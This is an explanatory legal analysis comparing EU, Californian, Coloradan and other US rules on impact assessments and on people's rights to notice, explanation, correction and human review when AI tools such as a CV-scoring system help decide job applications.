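Article 35 of the GDPR requires a *data protection impact assessment* (DPIA) before processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Such processing always includes automated evaluation that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. National authorities publish lists of further cases, which the Commission's data omnibus proposal would replace with a single EU list.

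For everything else, European guidelines recommend a DPIA if at least two of nine criteria apply. Francis and Gluck (2025), in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, give the list:

- evaluation or scoring
- automated decisions with serious effects
- systematic monitoring
- sensitive or highly personal data
- large scale
- combined datasets
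- vulnerable people
- new technology
- processing that prevents people from exercising a right or using a service or contract

The company with the CV tool meets at least four of these criteria before any employer uses it. The company processes 2 million applications, combines them with scraped profiles, uses a new technology, and handles CVs that reveal illnesses and union membership. A developer that trains a general chatbot on scraped web pages would meet much the same criteria, so it also needs a DPIA if the GDPR applies to it, even if it has no particular use in mind for the model. France's CNIL presumes that developing a system that the AI Act classes as high-risk requires a DPIA whenever personal data are involved.

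A DPIA must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures against those risks. The company's test of how many years of applications it needs belongs in the necessity assessment. The risks go beyond privacy, so the company would have to consider whether the model might reproduce part of a nurse's CV and whether it might unfairly rank nurses who trained abroad. It must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and where appropriate seek the views of the people affected, perhaps through a nurses' association.

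Normally, nobody outside the company reads the assessment unless the authority requests it. But under Article 36, the controller must consult the authority before processing starts if a high risk remains despite the safeguards. The authority has eight weeks to reply, which it can extend by six, and it can prohibit the processing. The controller itself judges whether the remaining risk is high, and the prospect of waiting up to 14 weeks gives it a reason to find its safeguards sufficient.

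Training and use need separate analysis because different organisations control them. The company assesses the training, and the German employer assesses its own use of the tool on applicants. As the employer's processor, the company has to help with the employer's assessment.

### The AI Act's two assessments

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimates them for normal use and foreseeable misuse. It then takes measures to address them and tests the system against metrics and thresholds it chose beforehand. If a new risk emerges after the sale, the provider must repeat these steps.

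Suppose the company finds that a two-year career break lowers a nurse's score, which would mostly hurt mothers. Article 9 prioritizes design changes over warnings to users where those changes are technically feasible. The company should first try removing employment gaps from the input, then check whether equally qualified nurses with and without a break reach the top 50 equally often. If the design change works, a warning to recruiters in the manual would not be enough on its own.

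This duty does not apply to general-purpose models as such. A different article requires makers of the largest ones to assess and reduce "systemic risks". That article covers large-scale harm to the public, not, for example, the effect of one training set on the people whose data it contains.

Only some deployers must carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* (FRIA). Article 27, as adopted in 2024, requires one from public bodies and from private firms that provide public services, such as healthcare or education. It also covers organisations that use high-risk systems to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. A university hospital in Munich that screens nurses with the CV tool would therefore need a FRIA, and a private care home probably would too. A car maker that screens engineers with the same tool would not, although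 hiring is a high-risk use in all three cases.

A FRIA must cover:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use the system
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific harms they could suffer
- human oversight
- what the deployer will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain

The deployer must finish the FRIA before first use and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. For hiring tools, both the FRIA and Article 9 apply from 2 December 2027. The exemption for systems already on the market by then also covers deployers, so the Munich hospital may never need a FRIA for a version that the company sold before that date and has not significantly redesigned.

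### California's list of six activities

According to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025), the state approved its rules on risk assessments on 22 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. They apply to anyone who counts as a business under the CCPA. Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026) describes the duty as a continuing one, which begins before the processing and lasts as long as it does. Where Article 35 of the GDPR uses an open standard, California has a closed list:

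1. selling personal information, or sharing it for targeted advertising
2. processing sensitive personal information, except for certain routine staff matters such as pay and benefits
3. using ADMT for a significant decision, such as whom to hire
4. inferring traits such as ability or reliability from the systematic observation of job applicants, students or workers
5. inferring traits from someone's presence in a sensitive location, such as a clinic or place of worship
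6. processing personal information to train certain technologies

The business must weigh the risks to people's privacy against the benefits to those people, the business and the public. It must state its purpose precisely, so "to improve our services" is too vague. It must also identify the minimum information it needs, how long it will keep the data, roughly how many people the data covers, what it has told those people and who will receive the data. If ADMT will make significant decisions, the business must explain the tool's logic and output. The regulations suggest eight kinds of harm to consider, including data breaches, discrimination and psychological harm.

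Staff who take part in the processing, such as the engineer who decides which fields of a CV to collect, must contribute to the assessment. At least one person who approves the assessment must have a say in whether the processing goes ahead.

Regulators see only part of this work. A business has 30 days to hand over a "risk assessment report" when asked, but the report can leave out the harms and benefits. The attorney general could learn that the company masks names and encrypts its files, but not that its own staff expected the tool to disadvantage nurses who trained abroad. The California Privacy Protection Agency removed the duty to document harms and benefits to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time", a phrase it uses for many of its cuts. Requiring businesses to give a written opinion on harm would also carry a legal risk in the US. In 2024 the Court of Appeals for the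 Ninth Circuit kept in place an order that blocked another Californian law from requiring businesses to assess whether their online services expose children to harmful content.

A business that starts one of the six activities now must do the assessment first. One that started before 2026 and continues has until 31 December 2027. The first filing, covering assessments from 2026 and 2027, is due by 1 April 2028, and filings for later assessments are due by 1 April of the year after the assessment. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) mentions "a summary of their risk assessment information". According to Francis and Gluck, this is closer to metadata than to a summary of findings: contact details, the period, the number of assessments by type of activity, the categories of information involved, and a senior executive's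 statement that the filing is true. An earlier draft would have required an abridged version of each assessment.

A business must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. *7155(a)(3)*, myctrl.tools' copy of the rule, gives numerous complaints about privacy risks as an example of such a change. If hundreds of applicants complain that the company trains on their CVs, the company can't wait for the next three-year review to update its assessment.

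California's final rules, unlike the draft, don't clearly forbid a business to proceed when the risks outweigh the benefits. Following the statute's wording, they only make it the "goal" of an assessment to restrict or prohibit such processing. A business that recorded an unfavourable balance and carried on would still create a document its opponents could use against it, so few businesses are likely to conclude that the risks outweigh the benefits.

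### Which training escapes California's rules?

Francis and Gluck call the training trigger new among the general state privacy laws. It applies when a business intends to use personal information to train ADMT for significant decisions, or to train facial recognition, emotion recognition or other technology that verifies people's identity, or that identifies or profiles them from their bodily characteristics. Training includes fine-tuning and retraining, so a company can't avoid the duty by adapting a model that someone else built.

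According to the text in myctrl.tools' *7150(b)(6)*, a business intends such a use if it already uses the information that way, plans to, lets others use it that way or markets it for that use. A Californian employer that gives its applications to the company for training could therefore need its own assessment of that decision, even though it trains nothing itself.

Even so, the trigger misses a lot of training, most importantly that of general-purpose models. The 2024 draft mentioned artificial intelligence more generally, including generating deepfakes and operating generative models. The California Privacy Protection Agency removed this wording and added an intent requirement, saying it wanted to address some of the highest-risk uses and reduce the number of assessments. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, had argued that the draft exceeded the agency's legal powers.

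Suppose a Californian developer trains a chatbot on the conversations of 10 million users and doesn't plan or market it for hiring, lending or similar decisions. California's training trigger doesn't apply, however personal the conversations are. The developer may still need a Californian assessment under the trigger for sensitive information if the chats cover users' health, but could avoid one if the conversations are ordinary. The GDPR would require a DPIA for the same project because of its scale, its novelty and the personal nature of the chats.

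If an employer later uses this chatbot to reject applicants without human involvement, the employer must assess that use. Section 7153 requires a business that trained ADMT on personal information and makes it available for significant decisions to give customers the facts they need for their own assessments. Francis and Gluck point out that "makes available" could cover every developer whose model a customer uses this way, or only those who market it for such decisions. Under the narrower reading, the employer would have to assess the chatbot even though its developer would not have to provide those facts.

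Training on public information is also largely exempt from California's assessment, because most public information doesn't count as personal information there. The company's Californian assessment would not cover most of its 500,000 scraped profiles, while its DPIA has to cover all of them.

The definition of ADMT excludes tools that leave real decisions to people. Training a CV tool triggers the duty if the company intends employers to reject applicants on the score alone. If its contracts require a qualified recruiter to analyse every CV, the company can argue that it isn't training ADMT. The privacy group EPIC (2025) objected to this exclusion because people tend to rely too much on automated output even when they formally decide. Other commenters thought the definition too broad, and the California Privacy Protection Agency replied that it covers only decisions without human involvement,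 which are a higher-risk use.

EPIC has the better argument on assessments. An assessment could show whether recruiters think for themselves, but under California's rules the employer has to answer that question before it knows whether it needs an assessment. The state's separate rules on employment discrimination cover tools that only support a human decision. They don't require an assessment, but they make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant when someone sues.

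### Data protection assessments in other states

Most other state privacy laws require a *data protection assessment* for selling data, targeted advertising, processing sensitive data and some kinds of profiling. Under Virginia's law, which is typical, a company must weigh the benefits of the processing against the risks to consumers, taking safeguards into account, and the attorney general can demand to see the assessment. Virginia also requires an assessment for any other processing with a heightened risk of harm. Utah and Iowa require no such assessment.

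Colorado's assessment rules are the most detailed. Like the GDPR's, its list of risky activities is open-ended, so new kinds of training could fall under it without a special rule. For profiling, the company must explain the training data, the system's logic, the degree of human involvement, and how it tested for fairness and unequal effects, including the results. If the profiling supports important decisions, the company must repeat the fairness evaluation every year. The assessment must show that the benefits outweigh the risks that remain after safeguards, and Francis and Gluck find that only Colorado clearly bars companies from proceeding otherwise.

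Colorado's rules apply only to activities that began after 1 July 2023, while California's also cover older ones. However, an older activity would count as new in Colorado if a company changed it enough to alter its risk.

None of this helps the nurses in the example, because job applicants aren't consumers under Colorado's or Virginia's privacy law. Neither law requires the company or the employers to do an assessment for them. A firm that ranks apartment applicants in Denver may have to test its tool for unequal effects every year, but an employer that ranks job applicants doesn't have to.

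### Colorado's impact assessments, repealed before they applied

Colorado had planned to close this gap with Senate Bill 24-205, the AI Act it passed in 2024, which covered employment as well as lending, housing and other important decisions. The act required deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and to complete an impact assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification.

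The deployer would have had to describe the system's purpose, benefits, inputs and outputs, and the metrics used to judge its performance. It would also have had to analyse foreseeable risks of discrimination and explain how it reduced those risks and monitored the system. The act exempted deployers with fewer than 50 staff if they met certain conditions, including not training the system on their own data. The act also required developers to supply the information that deployers needed.

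Colorado's AI Act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature delayed it to 30 June 2026. xAI then sued, and according to DWT's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, the attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcement. A federal court also paused enforcement until 14 days after its ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. On 14 May 2026, before the act took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced the requirements for risk management and impact assessments with documentation for deployers, notices to the people affected, and rights to correction and human review.

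Critics considered the old act too complex and too costly. Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, and the replacement passed both chambers with an overwhelming majority. The criticism has some merit. A deployer had to foresee discrimination by software it hadn't built, and a firm with 60 staff could hardly evaluate a language model. An assessment can also become an annual form that nobody reads.

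The argument for impact assessments is that they can reveal patterns that a notice to one person can't. Suppose 1,000 nurses apply to a hospital group in Colorado, 200 of whom trained abroad. The tool helps shortlist 240 of the 800 who trained in the US (30%), but only 30 of the 200 who trained abroad (15%). From 2027, each of the 170 rejected nurses who trained abroad should receive an accurate explanation of her own result. She can correct an error and request a review, but she can't see that nurses who trained abroad were shortlisted at half the rate of the others. The hospital group can see this from its own records, and the old act would have required it to check.

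Discrimination law still gives employers a reason to test their AI systems for discrimination voluntarily. DWT notes that under the new act, developers and deployers share liability for discrimination according to their fault, so a record of careful testing could help in court. But a test that finds a problem creates evidence that could be used against the employer, so a cautious lawyer might advise against running one. A legal duty to test removes that choice. The new notices therefore don't seem to make up for what applicants lose through the repeal, even if the old assessments were too burdensome for small deployers.

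Connecticut has a similar rule in its privacy law. Since August 2026, companies there have had to carry out impact assessments for new profiling used in important automated decisions, but the law doesn't protect job applicants.

### The assessments due for the CV tool

Suppose the company does business in California and trains partly on Californians' applications, and some employers let the tool reject applicants without human involvement.

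| Organisation | Assessment | When |
|---|---|---|
| Company with the CV tool | DPIA for the training | Before it obtains the data |
| Company with the CV tool | AI Act risk management | From 2 December 2027 |
| Company with the CV tool | California risk assessment for the training | Before it starts; by 31 December 2027 if it started before 2026 |
| German employer | DPIA for using the tool | Before the first use |
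| German employer, if it provides a public service | FRIA | Before the first use, from 2 December 2027 |
| Californian employer | California risk assessment for using the tool | Before the first use; by 31 December 2027 if it started before 2026 |
| Colorado employer | None | – |

The language model's developer also needs a DPIA if the GDPR applies to the model's training, but it needs no Californian assessment under the training trigger if it never intended the model for hiring.

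The Californian employer must complete its assessment even though the state's other ADMT rules, on notices and opt-outs, do not start until 2027. It may need one even if its recruiters read every CV, because CVs can reveal ethnicity, immigration status or union membership. The exception for routine staff matters would not help, since it covers employees and contractors but not applicants. The employer could respond that it infers nothing from these details. If so, the statute treats them as ordinary information for most purposes.

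A single DPIA, or a single assessment in California or Colorado, can cover a set of similar activities with similar risks. The Colorado Department of Law gives the example of a toy shop chain that sends children coupons on their birthdays and toy lists in November. The chain needs only one assessment for both mailings in all its stores. The company with the CV tool could cover monthly retraining in one document, as long as neither the data nor the risks change much.

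Both states also accept an assessment that a company wrote for another law if it contains everything their own rules require, or if the company adds what is missing. The GDPR prescribes what a DPIA must contain but not its form. The AI Act goes furthest in joining two assessments. Under Article 27(4), a FRIA complements a DPIA that already covers some of the points required in the FRIA. The Act lets deployers use the provider's instructions when preparing their DPIA. The table compares what each assessment must contain.

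| Content | DPIA | FRIA | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and description | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Need for the data | Yes | No | Yes, the minimum necessary |
| Risks to people | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not in the report |
| Safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Benefits | Not expressly | No | Yes, but not in the report |
| People affected | Usually, in the description | Yes, by group | Yes, approximate number |
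| Period and frequency of use | Not expressly | Yes | No |
| Human oversight | Only as a possible safeguard | Yes | Not expressly |
| Plan for when harm occurs, with complaints | Not expressly | Yes | No |
| Logic and output of the tool | Usually, in the description | Not expressly | Yes, if it makes significant decisions |
| Names of contributors and approvers | No | No | Yes |

The company's DPIA for the training would already contain most of what California requires. The company would have to add the benefits to each group, the number of people, the recipients, what it told people, its decision to go ahead, and the names of those who contributed and approved. This could fit on two or three extra pages. The company should also separate the Californians' applications from the rest, because a DPIA that treats all 2 million as one set would give the wrong numbers for California.

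To turn its DPIA into a FRIA, the Munich hospital would have to add how often and for how many years it will rank applicants, which groups the tool could harm, who may overrule the ranking, and where a rejected nurse can complain. These additions differ from California's and need more thought. The provider can supply the tool's known weaknesses from its risk management, but only the hospital knows whether its recruiters have time to read 400 CVs.

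Impact assessments written for one US state are harder to reuse in another than their similar headings suggest. JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations* says a business probably cannot rely on its existing assessments for other states to meet California's rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency is more encouraging about Colorado. It says Colorado's assessments overlap significantly with its own, and it used them as the model for its example of reuse. The two views are compatible because a thorough Colorado assessment needs a supplement to meet California's rules, while a short Virginia one may need a rewrite.

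### What assessments cost and how good they are

The available figures on cost are mostly forecasts. In 2012, before the EU adopted the GDPR, the Commission estimated that a DPIA would cost about €14,000 for a small project and €149,000 for a large one. Even the higher figure is less than 0.1% of the invented company's yearly turnover of €200 million, though it would be a significant expense for a start-up. California's privacy agency estimated that its 2024 draft rules would cost all businesses combined about $3.5 billion in the first year, and lowered this to about $1.2 billion after narrowing the rules. Both estimates also include cybersecurity audits and the rules on automated decisions, so they are a poor guide to the cost of one assessment.

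The law firm Willkie expects minor differences between the states' rules to increase costs significantly. This is a prediction by a firm that advises businesses, but it is plausible for a company that operates in 20 states and has to check each assessment against every state's list.

An authority's scrutiny can improve the quality of a DPIA. In October 2023 the British data protection authority, which applies a near-copy of Article 35, issued a preliminary notice against Snap. It suspected that the company had not properly assessed the risks of its chatbot My AI, especially to teenagers. Snap rewrote its assessment, and the authority accepted the new version in May 2024. By then the chatbot had been available for more than a year, which was too late because Article 35 requires the assessment before processing begins.

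A company can give Colorado's attorney general an assessment without losing the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice, and the assessment is exempt from public records requests. California's draft rules lacked this protection, and Francis and Gluck warn that businesses could respond by writing less candid assessments.

New York City's experience is the most relevant to the CV tool. Since 2023, employers there have needed a yearly independent bias audit before they use certain automated hiring tools, and they must publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit summaries from only 18. They could not conclude that the other 373 had broken the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides whether its tool does. California's definition leaves employers to make much the same judgment,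 and a business that concludes its recruiters make the hiring decisions has no assessment of its ADMT to file.

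## What can a person demand when AI helps decide about them?

Employers write impact assessments for themselves and the authorities, so a rejected applicant will rarely see one. She needs her own rights to find out what the software did and to challenge it. Suppose an intensive care nurse applies for a job at a hospital that uses the CV tool. The tool misreads her twelve years of experience as two and scores her 41 out of 100, and the hospital rejects her. Her rights depend on whether the hospital is in Munich, Los Angeles or Denver, and on how much of the decision a human made.

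The GDPR's rules on automated decisions are the only ones that could help her and clearly apply in December 2026. California's and Colorado's rules start to apply on 1 January 2027, and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems on 2 December 2027.

| | GDPR | AI Act | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated | Made with the help of a high-risk system | Made without human involvement | Those the output materially influences |
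| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes, in detail | Yes, but a public notice is enough |
| Explanation afterwards | On request | On request | On request | Automatic after a rejection, with more on request |
| Correction | Yes, for any decision | No separate right | Yes, under the general privacy law | Yes, but not of scores |
| Human review | Yes, where the law allows the automated decision | No individual right | Only if the employer chooses to offer an appeal | If commercially reasonable |
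| Refusal | Yes, with exceptions | No | Yes, but rarely for hiring tools | No |

### Munich: decisions without a human

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A job rejection has such an effect, and recital 71 gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The Court of Justice reads the article as a prohibition, so applicants don't have to object first.

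The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An employer that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant give her point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data.

Consent is as doubtful here as it is for training, so the hospital would probably rely on the contract exception. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the European data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. A hospital with 400 applications has a much weaker case, because one recruiter spending five minutes on each could read them all in about 33 hours. The Commission's data omnibus proposal would strengthen the hospital's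 case, because it would allow an automated decision under the contract exception even where a human could have made it.

The hospital may reply that a recruiter signs every rejection. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar defence in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A person who had been refused a loan asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weight of each factor, and argued that the lender made the decision.

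The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could be left without an explanation, because the lender would have to answer for the decision but usually couldn't explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

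*SCHUFA* concerned credit, but its reasoning fits hiring well, since a job offer is also an offer of a contract. If recruiters nearly always follow the CV tool's score, the scoring probably falls under Article 22 even though a human signs the letter. SCHUFA was a controller, whereas the company that provides the CV tool is probably the hospital's processor, so the nurse would ask the hospital to explain both the score and the rejection.

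If Article 22 applies, the hospital must tell applicants about the automated decision when it collects their data, and give them meaningful information about its logic and likely consequences. After the rejection, the nurse can ask for that information under Article 15. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice explained how much information she can expect. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check.

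The customer was entitled to learn the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough, because most people could not understand them. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. The nurse would immediately spot the mistake if such an explanation read: "Your score would have been 78 with twelve years of experience. We invited applicants with at least 60."

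A company also can't refuse an explanation simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much to disclose.

The nurse has the right to correct her data under Article 16, no matter who made the decision. She can have the two years changed to twelve, and the 2018 guidelines say the right may extend to the score itself. Correcting the record does not automatically reopen the decision. To have it reopened, she needs the right to contest it under Article 22 and a reviewer with the authority to change the result. The hospital normally has a month to answer her requests, and it may have hired someone else by then.

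### What the AI Act will add in Munich

The AI Act's rules protecting people affected by high-risk systems also cover software that only assists a human. Under Article 26(11), a hospital that uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about job applicants must tell them so. This duty will matter most where a recruiter makes a real decision and Article 22 of the GDPR therefore does not apply.

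Article 14 requires the provider to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and they must stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The hospital must assign this oversight to competent staff. These duties don't entitle the nurse to have her application reviewed again.

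Article 86 gives her the right to ask the hospital for a clear and meaningful explanation of the tool's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the hospital based its decision on the tool's output and the decision significantly affects her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already give her the same right. Article 86 could therefore help a nurse if a recruiter considered the score before rejecting her, but it is less specific than *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* about explaining how her own data produced the result.

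The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply until 2 December 2027. The nurse would be unwise to count on Article 86 before then either, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies hiring tools as high-risk does not apply until the same date. A lawyer could still argue that Article 86 has applied since August 2026, because it is outside the chapter that the AI omnibus postponed. Even after December 2027, she may have none of these rights if the hospital uses a version of the tool that was already on the market by then and has not changed significantly.

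### Los Angeles: a right to opt out, with a large exception for hiring

The Californian employer in the example is a for-profit hospital group that the CCPA covers. Many other hospitals are non-profits, so they would have no duties to the nurse under that law.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) treat the tool as automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) only if it "substantially replaces" the recruiter. The tool does not replace her in this sense if she understands its output, analyses it along with any other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

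Automatically rejecting everyone with fewer than 60 points would meet the definition. The hospital group would then have to give the nurse a *pre-use notice* before or when it collects the data it plans to put through the tool. The notice must state the specific purpose, such as choosing which nurses to interview. It must also explain which categories of personal information affect the output, how the employer uses that output and what role any human plays. The employer can combine this notice with its ordinary privacy notice to applicants and leave out trade secrets.

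In principle, the nurse can opt out. The employer must offer at least two ways to do so, including an online form if it deals with applicants online, and it can't make her prove her identity. If she opts out in advance, it may not run the tool on her application. If she opts out later, it must stop within 15 business days.

In hiring, either of two exceptions means an employer doesn't have to offer the opt-out. Under the first, the employer must instead let the applicant appeal to a human who considers what she submits and has the authority to overturn the decision. The second applies if the employer uses the tool solely to assess her ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. In that case the employer doesn't have to offer an appeal either, and only has to name the exception in its notice.

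A CV tool that ranks nurses by their qualifications seems to be what the hiring exception is meant for. The regulations don't set a maximum error rate or prescribe a test of whether a tool works, so the employer judges that first. One misread CV would hardly prove that the whole tool fails. The employer's risk assessment may contain useful evidence, but a nurse has no right to see it.

The word "solely" limits the exception. The regulations' definition of performance at work leaves out a person's union membership, off-duty whereabouts and interest in other jobs. If the tool also lowers the scores of nurses who seem likely to leave within two years, the employer would probably lose the exception and have to offer either an opt-out or an appeal.

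The right of access has no such exception for hiring. On request, the employer must explain in plain language why it used the tool, how the tool processed the nurse's information, what output it produced about her and how the employer used that output. She could learn that she scored 41 and that experience counted heavily. But she has to know to ask, because the California Privacy Protection Agency deleted a requirement to notify people after an adverse decision. The employer has 45 days to respond and can extend this to 90.

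Zweifel-Keegan points out that the ADMT rules don't include a right to correction. The nurse can instead use the CCPA's general right to correction to get her twelve years recorded. The employer's answer to her access request must explain how to exercise her other rights under that law. But if the employer relies on the hiring exception, the ADMT rules don't require it to reconsider her.

### Denver: an explanation within 30 days

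The Colorado General Assembly's 2026 statute applies to more decisions than California's rules but doesn't let anyone opt out. For the statute to apply, a tool's output must "materially influence" an important decision, for example through a score that affects who is shortlisted for a job. The statute doesn't cover a tool that only summarises CVs for a recruiter, without producing a score or recommendation that influences the outcome.

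The statute exempts many healthcare organisations, but not for employment decisions, so it covers the nurse's application to a hospital. Before using the tool, the hospital must notify applicants clearly and tell them how to get more information. A prominent notice near the online application form is enough.

If the hospital rejects the nurse, it must send her a more useful notice within 30 days. This notice must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, explain her rights and give her a simple way to request more details. These include the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the personal data it used, as far as the developer has supplied that information. The hospital can withhold trade secrets but must tell her if it does.

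Unlike the nurse in Los Angeles, she doesn't have to remember a notice from weeks earlier and ask whether software affected the result. But the Colorado explanation may be less precise, because the statute doesn't expressly require the hospital to disclose her score or how different data would have changed it. The hospital might adequately describe the tool's role by writing, "The tool ranked your application below those we shortlisted," without revealing that it had misread her experience.

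If she requests her data and finds the mistake, she can have it corrected. Colorado's general privacy law excludes job applicants, but the new statute sets that exclusion aside for this purpose. The right to correction covers factually incorrect or materially inaccurate data, not opinions, predictions or scores. The hospital must therefore correct the two years, but this right doesn't require it to change the 41.

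To get a different result, she has to ask for human review and reconsideration, which the hospital must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the tool's output. They must consider the relevant primary evidence, here her CV, and may not simply default to that output.

The statute doesn't define "commercially reasonable". A hospital would struggle to argue that spending five minutes reading one CV is commercially unreasonable. It would have a better argument against reopening hiring after someone else has signed a contract, and the law doesn't require it to keep the post vacant while a rejected applicant waits for her notice. The attorney general, who alone enforces these duties, has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on the notices and rights, and may also clarify what "materially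 influence" means. For hiring, it would be most useful to clarify whether an employer has to complete the review before it fills the job.

### Stronger rights for dismissed workers and rejected tenants

California gives employees more protection than job applicants. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) write in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other US state has such a ban.

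An employer that relies primarily on a system's output must have a human corroborate it. If the human can't corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employee must receive a written notice with the decision and can request a description of the data about them that the system used. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that earlier versions of the bill would have given workers a copy of the last 12 months of that data.

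SB 947 also applies to public employers and has no revenue threshold, so a nurse whom a California hospital dismisses can have stronger protection than an applicant it rejects. But the reviewer may corroborate the system's output with the same data the system used. If a faulty badge reader records a nurse as late 20 times, a manager could check the badge records and wrongly confirm that the nurse was late.

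The state's labour federation sponsored the bill, while CalChamber complained of overly broad definitions and undefined standards, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The complaint about undefined standards is fair for "primarily", which the act doesn't define. An employer that considers both a productivity score and a supervisor's report can't be sure which it relied on more.

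Minnesota's privacy law, in effect since 31 July 2025, offers more help after a mistake than California's ADMT rules or Colorado's statute. When profiling leads to an important decision about them, people can question the result and learn the reason for it. Where feasible, the company must also tell them what they could have done to get a different result, and what they could do in future. If the decision rested on inaccurate data, they can have the data corrected and the decision re-evaluated.

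If a Minneapolis landlord rejected a tenant because a screening tool confused two people with the same name, the tenant could therefore demand a new evaluation. The landlord would have to be large enough for the law to apply. The nurse couldn't use this right, because Minnesota's law, like most state privacy laws, doesn't protect job applicants.

### Thirty seconds with a CV

So far, the software has made most of the decision. Now suppose a recruiter sees the nurse's score of 41, looks at her CV for 30 seconds and rejects her.

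Under the GDPR, 30 seconds isn't automatically too short for a human decision by a recruiter in Munich, who can see in that time that an applicant has no nursing licence. The 2018 guidelines require meaningful oversight, not a "token gesture", by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts because the staff's involvement was hardly more than symbolic.

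The hospital's records would be the best evidence. If the recruiter checked 350 low-scoring applicants in just under three hours and invited none of them, the score probably determined the outcome, and *SCHUFA* supports applying Article 22. If she invited 30 of them, she was evidently using her own judgment. From December 2027, the AI Act's notice duty will apply in both cases, because the tool at least assisted the decision.

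The nurse's rights in California also depend on what the recruiter did. If she understood the score, weighed it against the CV and could have invited the nurse anyway, the tool isn't ADMT, and the nurse has no right to a pre-use notice, an explanation or an opt-out. If she only glanced at the CV, the rules apply. The regulations set no minimum reading time. The mistake suggests that she didn't analyse the CV, since anyone who did should have noticed twelve years of experience.

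The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) would have covered the nurse more clearly, because it included technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by producing a score that the reviewer uses as a primary factor. The agency later narrowed the text, partly to bring it closer to other jurisdictions' laws. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* also describes the change as a move towards the GDPR. But California's regulations have no equivalent of *SCHUFA*, which can bring a score under the GDPR even when someone else formally decides.

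Advocacy groups objected to the change. A reviewer who merely signs off on the score doesn't count as involved, so Greenlining (2025) overstated the problem when it argued that the change treats any process with the "bare minimum" of human involvement as free from risk. CDT (2025) raised a stronger, practical objection, pointing to the study of New York City employers in which researchers found the required notices from only 3%. If a Californian employer wrongly decides that its recruiters are sufficiently involved, the nurse receives no notice and has little reason to suspect that software scored her.

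Colorado's rules almost certainly apply to the 30-second rejection, because the recruiter used the score and it seems to have affected the result. The rules would still apply if she had studied the CV for half an hour, as long as the score helped decide the outcome. They would not apply if she had rejected the nurse only for lacking a Colorado licence, because the score would then have made no difference.

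People's rights differ because Article 22 of the GDPR and California's rules depend mainly on how much a human contributed to the decision, while Colorado's rules and the AI Act's depend on what the software contributed. An employer can avoid California's rules by training its recruiters and giving them time to read applications, which may help applicants even though they lose their formal rights. To avoid Colorado's rules, the employer would have to stop using the software's score in its decisions.

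### People who appear only in the training data

These rights over decisions don't help people whose data trained the tool if the tool never evaluates them. For example, one of the company's 2 million applications might be from a nurse in Dresden who applied in 2019. If she never applies to an employer that uses the tool, she has no decision to contest under Article 22 and no right to an explanation under Article 86. Someone in the same position in California or Colorado can't use those states' rules on automated decisions either.

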